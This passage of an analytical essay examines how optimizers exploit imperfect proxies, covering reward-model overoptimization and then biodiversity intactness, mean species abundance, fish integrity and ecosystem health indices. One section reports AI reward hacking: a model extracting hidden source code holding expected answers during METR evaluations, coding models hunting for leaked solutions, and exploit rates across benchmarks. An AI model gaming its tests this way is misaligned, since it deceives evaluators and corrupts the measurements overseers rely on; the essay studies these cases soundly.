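To measure how far a proxy can be pushed, an experimenter also needs to know the true value, which is expensive to collect when it is human judgement. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

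The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. One of their methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict results with up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the loss.

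Regressional error alone can't explain the fall, because under the calculation above a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues also caution that the gold model is not a person, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between the ratings people give and what they want.

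*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the approach of the 2022 experiments with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. It finds that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the two are about equal, optimizing harder brings no further gain and risks a loss. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. If ecological indices behave at all similarly, an index calibrated on a few hundred field sites can support only mild optimization, and even a large survey programme would raise that limit only modestly.

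### Current AI systems and their scorers

Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. More recent models do look for ways around the tests that score them, which is called reward hacking. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden strategies on some tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

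METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, though it thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect such rates.

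In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models from six developers, not including OpenAI, 20 problems from large open-source projects, in an environment with no network access and with the solutions removed. Nearly every model still looked for the existing solutions instead of working out its own, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui chose the problems for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often models do this in ordinary work. He interprets the behaviour as a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers leaked, not as a sign of intelligence.

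Other tests find large differences between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It also cites METR's 2025 reports of similar behaviour by OpenAI's o3. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), compares the 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model trained without the same reinforcement learning. It treats the difference as suggestive evidence that this training encouraged exploits in one family of models. The survey advises against pooling rates from different tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

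These results show that an optimizer can attack its scorer without anyone designing it to. But none of these systems was managing land, and a low rate on a coding test is weak evidence of how a model would treat a biodiversity index.

### What strength adds

A strong optimizer searches more widely than a weak one. Suppose a landowner scores five plans with the index from the calculation above, where value and error have equal variance. The best of the five will score about 1.6 on average, with an expected true value of 0.8. Software that scores a million independent plans will find one that scores about 6.9, with an expected true value of 3.4. The index overstates the software's plan by about four times as much as the landowner's, but the software's plan is also about four times as good. Wider search is therefore an advantage if the errors are light-tailed and independent of value. If the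 errors are heavy-tailed, searching a million plans mainly increases the chance of choosing one with a large error.

Strong optimizers also leave the range in which people have checked an index. Ecologists fit and test their models on existing landscapes, such as farms, plantations, towns and old forests. A program that can freely combine land uses, species introductions and watering schedules may propose a landscape unlike any of these, where nobody knows whether the index still tracks what it is meant to measure. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

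A strong optimizer may influence the measurement. A weak planning tool can't alter the survey data it receives, but a system that also decides where to place cameras, which records to discard and when to send surveyors out could raise the index without changing the land. This can happen without malice, since a system that learns by trial and error will come to place cameras beside waterholes if that raises the count.

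### When a proxy holds up

A proxy can't mislead if it ranks all the available options in the same order as their true value, but this condition is hard to meet. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Joar Skalse and others, who found that if improving one objective never worsens another, the two must rank all policies identically, except in trivial cases. A planner's index may meet the condition by luck when it has to rank only five ordinary ways to manage a hay meadow.

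Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that gains in a proxy are gains in true value if the machine holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, and the proxy assigns the others the same value as the person does. They concede that holding the omitted attributes constant is hard when they are numerous and unknown. In the soil example, a rule against disturbing the ground would protect many unlisted animals, but it would also forbid some useful management.

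Another remedy is to revise the proxy. In the same model, the person can guarantee some improvement by always including the attributes that matter most at the moment and replacing the proxy before conditions change much. This guarantee assumes that the machine wastes no resources and doesn't move too fast. For reward models, Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh human feedback in several rounds should reduce the later loss but not regressional error.

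To make a measure harder for people or software to game, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) suggests keeping parts of it secret, randomizing it, using several measures or choosing the measure after the work is done. It also recommends imagining how people could game a measure before adopting it. A conservation agency could pick its survey plots at random at the end of each year, so that landowners could not plant orchids only where surveyors would look. Secrecy may make people distrust a score, though, because they can't inspect it. These methods also don't help when the goal itself is incoherent, as it may be when a committee's members want different things from the same meadow.

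## Biodiversity intactness and mean species abundance

The Biodiversity Intactness Index (BII) and mean species abundance (MSA) both compare the species at a site with those in a reference state. Their formulas are simple enough that we can use arithmetic alone to work out which landscapes an optimizer would choose if either index were its objective.

### The 2005 formula

Scholes and Biggs defined the BII as a weighted average:

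BII = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Rᵢⱼ Aⱼₖ Iᵢⱼₖ / Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Rᵢⱼ Aⱼₖ

The letter i stands for a group of species, j for a type of ecosystem and k for a land use. I is the population impact, which is the group's present population under that land use divided by its reference population. R is the number of the group's species in that ecosystem, and A is the area under that land use. An impact therefore counts more if it affects many species or a large area.

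A hypothetical grassland has 900 plant species and 100 vertebrate species, and half of it is grazed and half ploughed. Plants are at 95% of their reference populations on the grazed half and 45% on the ploughed half, while vertebrates are at 80% and 20%. Plants average 70%, vertebrates average 50%, and the BII is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68%. Because plants have nine-tenths of the weight, the score would still rise if a program raised the plant average by one point and let the vertebrate average fall by eight.

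Scholes and Biggs acknowledged the "overwhelming effect of plants" and tried counting functional groups instead of species. A functional group is a set of species with similar size, diet and reproduction. This raised South Africa's total score only from 79.6% to 81.0%, although the score for mammals changed much more.

The formula also averages over species rather than counting individuals, although Scholes and Biggs describe their 84% for southern Africa as the share of wild organisms that persist. For the native species in the hay meadow, averaging over species gave 75%, while counting individuals gave 89%.

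### Estimates from specialists

Scholes and Biggs obtained the estimates behind the 84% by interviewing at least three experts on each of five groups (plants, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians) about land uses ranging from protected areas to cities. Each expert gave about 300 estimates in roughly five hours, for a total of 4,650.

Scholes and Biggs could compare the expert estimates with only 19 results from field studies. The correlation was 0.47, so the estimates account for about 22% of the variation in the field results. That is weak support, though the field studies may be part of the reason for the low correlation. For the two groups with several comparable studies, the field results disagreed with one another more than the experts did. The margin of ±7 points around the 84% comes from disagreement between experts, so it would not reveal an error that they all shared.

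*A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa* (Clements, Biggs and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Its 200 experts gave independent estimates, discussed the pooled results and then revised their figures. The final estimate put species abundance in the region at 76% (±14 points) of its level before colonial and industrial change, which the paper dates to around 1700. For southern Africa alone, the new figure was 80%.

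In the 2005 study, mammals had the lowest score of the five groups, at 71%. Clements and colleagues found that large mammals had fared far worse than the rest, with large herbivores at 20–52% of their reference abundance, depending on the type, and large carnivores at 25–51%. Grasses and wildflowers that tolerate disturbance are at 90% or more. Because the assessment covers roughly 45,000 plant species and only 5,400 vertebrates, a region can lose more than half of its large mammals and still score 76%.

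A hypothetical savanna has 2,000 native species, including 40 large mammal species at a third of their former numbers. Killing all of these large mammals would lower the BII by about 0.7 points, and a rise of 0.7 points among the other 1,960 species would offset the loss.

In both African assessments, software assigns a land use to each square of the map, and the square's score comes from the experts' estimates for that land use. Clements and colleagues also adjust for how intensively people use the land. A planner can therefore raise the score by moving land from one class to another. Strictly protected land averages 95%, and unprotected land that nobody has ploughed, planted or built on averages 79%. Clements and colleagues concede that they may overestimate intactness in ineffective reserves, so a new legal designation could raise the score even if the land and its use stayed the same.

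If the designation were effective, an optimizer would favor it for a different reason. Unprotected, untransformed land covers 80% of the region, and its forests and rangelands sustain more than 500 million people. If strict protection raised all of this land to the average score for reserves, the regional score would rise by about 13 points. The formula does not penalize evicting the residents. Clements and colleagues instead use the same data to recommend policies that help people and wildlife share the land.

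### Total abundance multiplied by similarity

The Natural History Museum's version of the BII multiplies the ratio of present to reference total abundance by the similarity between the present and reference communities. *Comparing mean species abundance and the biodiversity intactness index*, a December 2025 preprint by Stimpson, Bull and Milner-Gulland, gives the formula for this version at a single site.

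Let C be the number of individuals at the reference site and P the number at the site now. To find the shared abundance S, take the smaller of the two counts for each species and add up the results. The individuals left over number P − S at the present site and C − S at the reference site. Call the smaller of these two remainders U. The similarity is then

similarity = 1 − U / (S + U)

Since S + U equals whichever of P and C is smaller, the similarity simplifies to S / min(P, C). Multiplying it by P/C gives S/C when the present total is no larger than the reference total, and (S/C) × (P/C) when it is larger. Both cases fit into one line:

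BII = (S/C) × max(1, P/C)

The first factor cannot exceed 1. The second has no upper limit, so the site-level BII has none either.

For the hay meadow, S is 590, C is 1,000 and P is 1,100, so the BII is 0.59 × 1.1 = 0.65. Bringing back all ten skylarks would raise it to 0.67, and so would planting 29 more garden lupins. Stimpson and colleagues point out that new species don't affect the BII until the total passes the reference total. Beyond that point, every extra individual of any species raises the BII.

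MSA follows a simpler rule, the average of capped ratios already worked out for the meadow:

MSA = (1/n) Σ min(present / reference, 1)

where n is the number of species at the reference site. Species that were not there don't enter the sum. *A Global Assessment of Plant and Animal Community Responses to Forest Management*, which applies MSA to field data, drops any species found only at the managed sites. Each of the remaining species has equal weight, however common it was. The meadow's MSA is 0.55, and restoring the ten skylarks would raise it to 0.75. One returning skylark adds as much as 40 returning cowslips, so an optimizer would probably start with the skylarks, as many conservationists would.

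### High scores without the original community

Suppose a reference site holds two native species with 50 individuals each. At a matching site, a manager reduces each native species to 5 individuals and releases 1,000 individuals of new species. Dividing the shared abundance (10) and the present total (1,010) by the reference total (100) gives a BII of 0.1 × 10.1 = 1.01. The managed site therefore scores slightly higher than the reference site, whose BII is 1, even though the managed site's MSA is 0.10.

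A manager can get a similar result without any new species arriving. If one native species disappears and the other grows from 50 to 200, the shared abundance is 50 and the total is 200. The BII is then 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, a perfect score, even though the site has lost half its species. The MSA is 0.5.

Stimpson and colleagues applied the BII and MSA to about 1,200 pairs of sites from two databases of field studies. The BII for ground beetles was 231, or 23,100%, at one site on land that alternates between crops and other uses, and 175 at a pasture. The same sites had MSA scores of 0.5 and 0.75. Dozens of new beetle species had moved in, often in very large numbers, while the few species from the natural vegetation had become scarce or vanished. Since S/C cannot exceed 1, the site that scored 231 must have had at least 231 times as many beetles as its reference site, which suggests that the reference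 catch was tiny. In a plain average over all 1,200 pairs, these two sites would add about 0.34, or 34 percentage points. BII scores for single sites can therefore have the heavy tail that makes hard selection for high scores unreliable.

On most sites, the two indices give similar rankings. Stimpson and colleagues report a Kendall rank correlation of 0.63 for the real sites, so, ignoring ties, the BII and MSA put about 81% of site pairs in the same order. In simulated communities, they agreed least where species richness fell from high to middling and total abundance rose. Few ordinary landscapes look like that, but a program set to maximize the BII would seek them out, because the extra individuals raise the score and the loss of species may lower it only a little.

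### The fixes and what they leave open

Stimpson and colleagues describe two restrictions that would make the BII fit the idea of intactness better: counting only species from the reference site, and reading the index only between 0 and 1. Clements and colleagues use the 2005 approach of averaging ratios and cap each ratio at 2. The table applies these rules to the site with two natives.

| Site now | Average ratio, each capped at 2 | Site BII | Site BII, natives only | Site BII, natives only, score capped at 1 | MSA |
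|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natives at 5 and 5, plus 1,000 newcomers | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Natives at 0 and 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Natives at 200 and 200 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Natives at 50 and 50, plus 1,000 newcomers | 1.00 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Counting only native species stops newcomers from raising the BII, but a boom in one native can still raise it. Stimpson and colleagues state that the similarity component always equals 1 under their restrictions. That is true if no native increases, but if two natives go from 50 each to 0 and 200, the similarity is 0.5, and the doubled total brings the BII back to 1 despite the loss of a species. In general, a species that made up a fraction f of the reference community can bring the BII to 1 on its own if its population grows by a factor of 1/f². A species that made up half the community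 has to quadruple, and one that made up a fifth has to grow 25-fold.

Capping the whole score at 1 removes the incentive to exceed the reference level, but a site can still reach 1 if gains in some species offset losses in others. The cap also doesn't correct misleading scores below 1. At one site in a Brazilian savanna, all the native ant species had fallen to zero or nearly zero, giving an MSA of 0.007, but one very abundant new species brought the BII to 0.69. The cap of 2 in the African assessment limits how much one species can raise the average, but a species that doubles still offsets one that disappears.

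MSA caps each native species' score separately, so an increase in one can't offset the loss of another. This makes it a much safer objective than biodiversity intactness. However, a site with a thousand non-native species still gets a full score if they have not yet reduced the natives. If deer quadruple, MSA falls only once their browsing reduces another native species. Because MSA is an average, losing one species in a hundred lowers the score as much as a 1% decline in all of them.

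Stimpson and colleagues recommend choosing between the indices by purpose. They prefer MSA for measuring how far a company has degraded a site, because it runs from 0 for a destroyed site to 1 for an intact one. They prefer the BII for what they call stewardship, in which companies manage land that may flourish beyond its baseline, with less concern for which species live there. Companies would then earn credit for raising their BII, possibly with alien species included. This is a reasonable way to describe a new mixture of species that has turned out well, but as an incentive it gives the largest reward for having the most organisms on a site. The farmland beetle example suggests that some companies could earn credit by ploughing their land.

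### How the published maps differ

The published BII maps come from statistical models, not from the site formula. Cooke, Burton and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change*. They fitted two models to field studies from PREDICTS, a global database of comparisons between sites under different land uses. One model predicts total abundance from land use, and the other predicts how similar a site's community is to that of a reference site. Multiplying the two predictions gives a BII for each land use. Because the database held too little data from Britain alone, they used 19,828 sites from temperate regions around the world.

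Fitting models to thousands of sites dampens the extreme scores, but multiplying two averages can introduce another error. Suppose one field has twice the reference total and a similarity of 0.2, and another has half the reference total and a similarity of 0.8. Each field has a BII of 0.4. But the average total is 1.25 and the average similarity is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.63. The real models transform their data and include other variables, so the size of this effect on the maps is unclear, but it would inflate scores wherever high totals coincide with low similarity.

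*The Biodiversity Intactness Index may underestimate losses* (Martin, Green and Balmford, 2019) lists modelled scores that could seriously mislead an optimizer. In an analysis of the United Kingdom, the BII peaked at over 95% in large plantations of non-native conifers and exceeded 50% even in the centres of large cities. If an old oak wood scored 97% and a spruce plantation 95%, an optimizer that gave any real weight to timber income would replace the oaks with spruce.

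In the same critique, Martin and colleagues examined the global BII map that Tim Newbold and colleagues published in 2016. The map gave eastern Madagascar a score above 90%, although 34 of the country's 98 lemur species have declined by at least 30% in four decades. Martin and colleagues then compared the map with estimates of how much plant biomass remains, relative to undisturbed land, in 32 biodiversity hotspots. These are regions with many species found nowhere else that have lost at least 70% of their original vegetation. Hotspots with less of their biomass left tended to have higher BII scores (rank correlation −0.595).

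Martin and colleagues accept that the biomass estimates have errors. Biomass also differs from species abundance, since a logged forest may lose half its timber and keep most of its species. That difference could explain why the two measures disagree or are only loosely related, but it does not easily explain why more clearing would go with higher intactness.

The journal published a reply to Martin and colleagues the same year, and Newbold later helped revise the estimates for tropical and subtropical forests. *Annual changes in the Biodiversity Intactness Index* (De Palma, Hoskins and colleagues, 2021) put these forests at 61.7% in 2012, compared with an average of 92% on the 2016 map. The revised figure is far below the 90% proposed earlier as a planetary boundary.

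Almost all of that 30-point drop came from changes in the calculation, including stricter maps of primary forest (forest that people have never cleared), models fitted only to tropical and subtropical forests, the addition of roads, and a stricter reference state. By the revised method, the forests' BII fell by only 1.9 points between 2001 and 2012. A ministry whose budget depended on the score would gain about 16 times as much by going back to the old method as by preventing eleven years of loss.

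The revision addresses part of the criticism, but De Palma and colleagues say they still have trouble with plantations, which they treated much like intensively used regrowth. The African assessment also differs sharply from the 2016 map. The experts' estimates make Rwanda (48%) and Nigeria (53%) the least intact countries in sub-Saharan Africa, whereas the map puts both above 90%. A fund that prioritized the countries with the lowest scores would rank these two first using the experts' estimates and near the bottom using the map. The experts' ranking is more plausible, because these countries have the highest share of cropland in the region. Clements and colleagues also found that their scores matched other maps of human pressure better than the 2016 map did, though all these maps rely on similar land-cover data.

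### The reference state as the goal

A poorly chosen reference state makes a monitoring agency's reports misleading, but an optimizer with that reference state in its objective selects actions to move the ecosystem toward it, or toward any other state that scores the same.

De Palma and colleagues compared forests with primary vegetation that people barely use. Cooke and colleagues, in their work on Britain, also accepted lightly used primary vegetation and older regrowth as reference sites, which they say probably raises their BII values. For example, if the reference sites have lost a fifth of their original abundance, a site with 60% of the original abundance scores 75%. An optimizer that stops at a score of 100% would leave abundance a fifth below its original level.

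A wrong reference state can also reward changes that damage an ecosystem. A program that used forest as the reference state for a natural grassland would count every new tree as progress. Clements and colleagues write that global assessments often fail to separate Africa's natural rangelands from planted pasture. As a result, planners have marked large areas of supposedly degraded rangeland for restoration by planting trees, which can harm the wildlife and the people who graze animals there.

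Climate change makes a fixed reference state harder to defend, even if it was right at first. Cooke and colleagues project that by 2070, if emissions stay close to their current course, the plant community that the climate could support at a typical British location will differ from today's by 34–35%. To keep the MSA at 1, a program might have to water, shade and replant species that the climate no longer suits. Plants that spread north on their own would not raise the score of their new location, even if they had to move there to survive. A designer could update the reference state every decade, but then some past losses would no longer count, and a program able to influence the update could gain by letting a species disappear just before it. Some critics go further and call any definition of an intact state subjective.

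### What intactness leaves out

MSA does well on the test of identity. If ten common birds replaced the meadow's ten skylarks, its MSA would fall by 0.2 from the reference value of 1. The site-level BII would fall by only 0.01, because the skylarks made up 1% of the individuals.

Neither index measures extinction risk. In the African BII, the disappearance of a plant found only in one square kilometre lowers the regional score by the same amount as a 1% decline of a widespread plant over 100 square kilometres, if the squares contain equal numbers of species. Rolston would see the first as the end of a line of descent and the second as an ordinary yearly decline. Clements and colleagues found lower intactness, on average, among vertebrates that the international Red List classes as more threatened. But the averages differed little and species within each threat category varied widely, and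 they caution against using the BII to judge single species.

The indices give wild animals the same score as an equal number of closely managed ones. A population of 90 voles also scores the same whether the voles live out their lives or die and are replaced every month. Ecological function affects the scores only if it changes abundance, so a site whose plants no longer set seed can keep a perfect MSA if staff replant every year.

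The published maps account for history only slightly, through land-use classes that separate primary vegetation from regrowth. An old forest can therefore score higher than a replica on a former mine, but the difference reflects the species that regrowth usually lacks, not the broken continuity that mattered to Elliot. The British maps include mature regrowth among the reference sites, so a wood that grew back after clearing can belong to the same reference class as one that was never felled.

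## Ecosystem health and ecological integrity scores

Biodiversity intactness and MSA describe a site's species. Stimpson and colleagues note that ecologists sometimes present them as interchangeable measures of the species composition part of ecological integrity. Integrity scores are usually meant to cover structure and function as well. Ecosystem health scores measure how well an ecosystem works, and some need no reference state. Because these scores combine several measurements into one number, an optimizer may be able to raise the number while one of the measurements collapses.

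### Scoring a stream by its fish

In his 1981 paper *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities*, the American ecologist James Karr proposed what became the Index of Biotic Integrity. Regulators mostly tested streams for contaminants, and Karr thought this missed other damage, such as altered flows, heated water and lost habitat. Fish respond to all of these, and technicians can identify most fish on the bank.

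A biologist catches a representative sample of fish from a stream and grades it on twelve metrics. The biologist gives each metric 5, 3 or 1 points, depending on how close it is to what they would expect in an undisturbed stream of similar size in the same region, so the total runs from 12 to 60. Karr suggested calling 57 to 60 excellent and 23 or less very poor, and he gave a site without fish a zero.

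Karr relied on a trained biologist who knew the local fish to set the expectations. Later versions base them on surveys of reference streams. Iowa DNR's *FIBI*, for example, uses 100 sites that represent the least impacted streams in their regions. The least impacted stream in a farming region may still have lost many of its fish. Karr had already found that excellent fish communities were difficult or impossible to locate in many parts of North America.

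Two of Karr's sites show how much information a total score can leave out. Wertz Woods is a small headwater stream beside a woodlot in Indiana, and Station 220 is on the much larger Fox River in Illinois.

| Metric | Wertz Woods | Points | Station 220 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 9 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Fish in the sample | 122 | 5 | 106 | 5 |
| Darter species | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Sunfish species, except green sunfish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
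| Sucker species | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Species intolerant of disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Omnivores | 16% | 5 | 25% | 3 |
| Insect-eating minnows | 66% | 5 | 19% | 3 |
| Green sunfish | 0% | 5 | 9% | 3 |
| Top carnivores | 0% | 1 | 1% | 3 |
| Hybrids, and diseased or damaged fish (two metrics) | Full marks | 10 | Full marks | 10 |
| **Total** | | **44** | | **44** |

Karr's index gives nine species in a small stream more points than fourteen in a larger one because a small stream should hold fewer. Wertz Woods has plenty of insect-eating minnows but no sensitive species or top carnivores. Station 220 has kept two sensitive species, but it has more omnivores and green sunfish, which thrive in degraded water. The two streams probably need different kinds of help. Karr wanted people to use the total only alongside the metrics behind it, which an optimizer that receives only the total can't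 do. He also hesitated to publish class boundaries because he feared readers would accept them uncritically.

At Station 220, replacing six omnivores in the sample with other fish would bring their share below 20%, Karr's guideline for a good site, and add two points. Losing one of the two sensitive species would subtract two points, if it belonged to none of the families that the index scores separately. A program could make both changes and leave the total at 44. The index also scores in steps, so cutting omnivores from 44% to 21% would probably add no points. A program would therefore put its effort into whichever metrics were just short of a threshold.

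The steps also have the advantage of limiting how much one very abundant species can raise the total, because a metric adds no more points once it reaches 5. The site-level BII has no such limit. But a manager could still raise the score for top carnivores by releasing hatchery bass before the survey.

### Vigour, organization and resilience

Costanza (2012), in *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, rejects a return to some earlier state as the general goal of management. He cites the argument that Aboriginal Australians caused the extinction of many large herbivores and, with regular fires, turned closed woodland into open woodland that then lasted 10,000 years. Science alone can't determine which of the two woodlands a restorer should aim for. Costanza instead judges an ecosystem by its performance:

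H = V × O × R

V is vigour, the system's activity or productivity. O is organization, which covers the diversity of the system's parts and the connections between them. R is resilience, the system's ability to keep its structure and behaviour under stress. O and R run from 0 to 1, while V has no upper limit.

Costanza and Mageau (1999), in *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, describe how to estimate each factor. Vigour is the easiest, since ecologists can measure how much plant matter an ecosystem produces or how much material flows through its food web. For organization, they propose a statistic called average mutual information:

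AMI = Σ (Tᵢⱼ / T) log(Tᵢⱼ T / (Tᵢ T′ⱼ))

Tᵢⱼ is the flow of food from species i to species j, T is the sum of all flows, Tᵢ is everything that leaves i, and T′ⱼ is everything that enters j. The AMI is high when knowing where a unit of food came from makes it much easier to predict where it goes. For two insects that eat equal amounts, the AMI is 1 bit if each eats a different plant and 0 if each eats both plants equally.

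To measure resilience, a modeller can simulate increasing stress until the system shifts into another state, then divide the greatest stress it survived by the time it takes to recover. A possible substitute is overhead, which measures spare pathways in the food web. In the insect example, overhead is 0 for the specialists and 2 bits for the generalists. Both food webs would therefore score zero for health if AMI were used for organization and overhead for resilience. For this reason, Costanza and Mageau look for a balance between organization and resilience, which differs between ecosystems such as estuaries and the open ocean.

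The formula contains no such balance for vigour. Suppose a lake has a vigour of 100 and scores 0.8 for both organization and resilience, so H is 64. If fertilizer triples its vigour and lowers the other two factors to 0.5, H rises to 75. Had resilience fallen to 0.4, H would have dropped to 60, so a small error in resilience, the hardest factor to measure, can determine whether pollution counts as an improvement. Costanza says that over-fertilized waters are unhealthy because losses of organization and resilience usually more than outweigh the rise in metabolism. That may be true of most polluted lakes, but an optimizer would search for the exceptions. A program could go on raising vigour, whereas perfecting both organization and resilience could raise the original lake's score by only 56%.

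Costanza and Mageau's data show that high vigour, measured as total flow, does not always indicate a healthy ecosystem. Of the six estuaries they compared, the two with the greatest total flow were the relatively pristine Kromme and the Swartkops, which is heavily polluted by farms and industry. They also followed a simulated plankton community after a pulse of nutrients from deep water. By the eighteenth day it had returned to the efficient, nutrient-poor state typical of the open ocean. Total flow is low in that state, so maximizing vigour × organization × resilience (V × O × R) could mean fertilizing the ocean indefinitely.

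Costanza counts people as part of ecosystems, so his index has no preference for places without people. He also accepts new combinations of species as healthy if they perform the desired functions. A program could therefore replace a whole native community without lowering its score, which Rolston would regard as a great loss.

### Health scores from maps

Regional studies usually replace the food-web measurements with maps. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal interaction and attribution analysis of ecosystem health and human activities*, scored about 520,000 square kilometres of forest and grassland in northern China. They estimate vigour from satellite data on plant growth, and organization from the pattern of land cover. Their health score is the fourth root of the product of vigour, organization, resilience and a score for ecosystem services such as carbon storage and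 food production. They report that health rose by 25.1% between 2000 and 2023.

The study takes resilience from a table of coefficients for each land-cover type. Combining the table's two columns with the study's weights gives 0.94 for forest, 0.66 for grassland, 0.48 for farmland and 0.14 for desert. With the other three factors unchanged, planting trees on natural grassland would raise the health score by about 9%. Turning desert into farmland would raise it by 36%, before counting any extra plant growth. Some of the region's desert may be degraded land that would benefit from planting, but the table doesn't distinguish it from natural desert, or old-growth forest from new plantations. The table also partly explains the high scores that Pang and colleagues found in primary forest.

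Other studies estimate the same factors differently. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Assessment and Driving Factors of Ecosystem Health*, estimate vigour from satellite measurements of greenness and, like Pang and colleagues, use fixed land-use coefficients for resilience. *Analysis of interrelated characteristics between ecosystem services and ecosystem health*, which covers the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong, uses modelled habitat quality in place of resilience. None of these methods measures how an ecosystem recovers from an applied stress, real or simulated.

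### What a forest integrity map can see

The Forest Landscape Integrity Index, which Hedley Grantham and colleagues published in 2020, covers the world's forests and rates about 40% of them as relatively intact. It combines forest extent with pressure from infrastructure, farming and forest loss, then adds inferred damage up to 12 kilometres from forest edges and the loss of connections between forests. A related index for moist tropical and subtropical forests adds canopy cover and height.

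Grantham's index uses no species data, so it can fail to detect that a forest has lost its animals if the trees are still standing. In *Response*, part of an exchange with Grantham's group, Plumptre and colleagues (2022) show how much this can matter. A common map of human pressure classes 43.4% of the world's land as intact habitat, but they found that only 2.9% of land had lost no species since 1500, counting sites of at least 10,000 square kilometres. Most of the lost range belonged to mammals heavier than 10 kilograms.

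Plumptre and colleagues call their standard extremely high, because one lost species disqualifies a site, and they admit that their range maps are approximate. But the gap is too wide for a planner to ignore. A program maximizing the forest index could raise its score by closing a road or reconnecting two forests, which would often help wildlife, but not by returning elephants to a forest where hunters had killed them all.

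### Whether an ecosystem can be healthy

Some critics reject the idea of ecosystem health. Costanza quotes the environmental scientist Glenn Suter, who argued in 1993 that ecosystems are not organisms and so lack properties of organisms such as health. In *Can Ecosystems Malfunction?*, the blogger jdrakephd argues that a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning regardless of what anyone wants from it, because natural selection gave the heart its function. Ecosystems do not reproduce, and selection has not shaped them as units, so a wetland can malfunction only relative to somebody's purpose, such as filtering a town's water.

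Rapport (1995), in *Ecosystem Health*, replies that ecosystems don't have to be organisms to be diagnosed. An ecologist can look for signs of distress, measure resilience and assess threats, much as a doctor would. Costanza also accepts that ecosystems are not organisms and do not keep their internal conditions steady as bodies do, but he thinks the two share other properties because both are complex living systems. He agrees that health is a normative concept, meaning that it implies a goal, and considers this an advantage because some goal always drives environmental decisions.

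These replies justify using health to evaluate ecosystems, but someone still has to choose the standard. In a philosophy thesis, Davis (2024) argues that measuring ecosystem health depends on value judgements about which systems to compare and about what makes an ecosystem the same one over time. Costanza and Mageau make the second kind of judgement when they describe nutrient pollution in lakes as ending the life of a clear-water system and beginning that of a murky one. They call the process unhealthy because it cut the first system's life short. Someone who started from the murky lake could score it as a healthy system. A designer would have to specify which of the two systems the optimizer should preserve.

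### Whether integrity is real and valuable

Yasha Rohwer and Emma Marris extended the dispute to integrity in a 2021 paper, *Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable*. According to Plumptre and colleagues, Rohwer and Marris mainly argue that people define integrity in many ways, so it is clearer to use the specific definitions than the word. Karr, Larson and Chu argued the opposite in *Ecological integrity is both real and valuable*.

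Plumptre and colleagues would keep the word "integrity" because it helps to express complex ideas, but they agree that researchers should say what they are measuring. *A landscape framework for an environmental land use ethic* separates two definitions of integrity, the capacity of a living system to organize and renew itself and the absence of human alteration. The hay meadow could meet the first definition but not the second. *Quantitative Assessment of Forest Ecosystem Integrity and Authenticity Based on Vegetation*, a 2026 study of two Chinese reserves, found forests that scored high on closeness to their natural state but only moderately on integrity. A designer who asked an optimizer for "integrity" without choosing a definition could get very different forests, depending on which definition the optimizer used.

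A deeper doubt is whether an ecosystem is a whole that could be intact. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* cites fossil evidence that species move individually, so that few, if any, of today's land communities existed in their present form 10,000 years ago. Callicott answers that the membership of human communities changes too. This is a good answer to the claim that a changing group can't be a community, but it gives no scale for measuring how intact a community is.

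Karr's stream data offer some support for the idea that the metrics reflect a single underlying property, since most of them decline together from his excellent site to his very poor ones. Farming and sewage could also produce this pattern by damaging many separate things at once. Either way, the pattern makes the total score informative, but only while nobody is manipulating the metrics individually. A program that removed omnivores and stocked bass would raise the grades on two metrics and leave the others unchanged.

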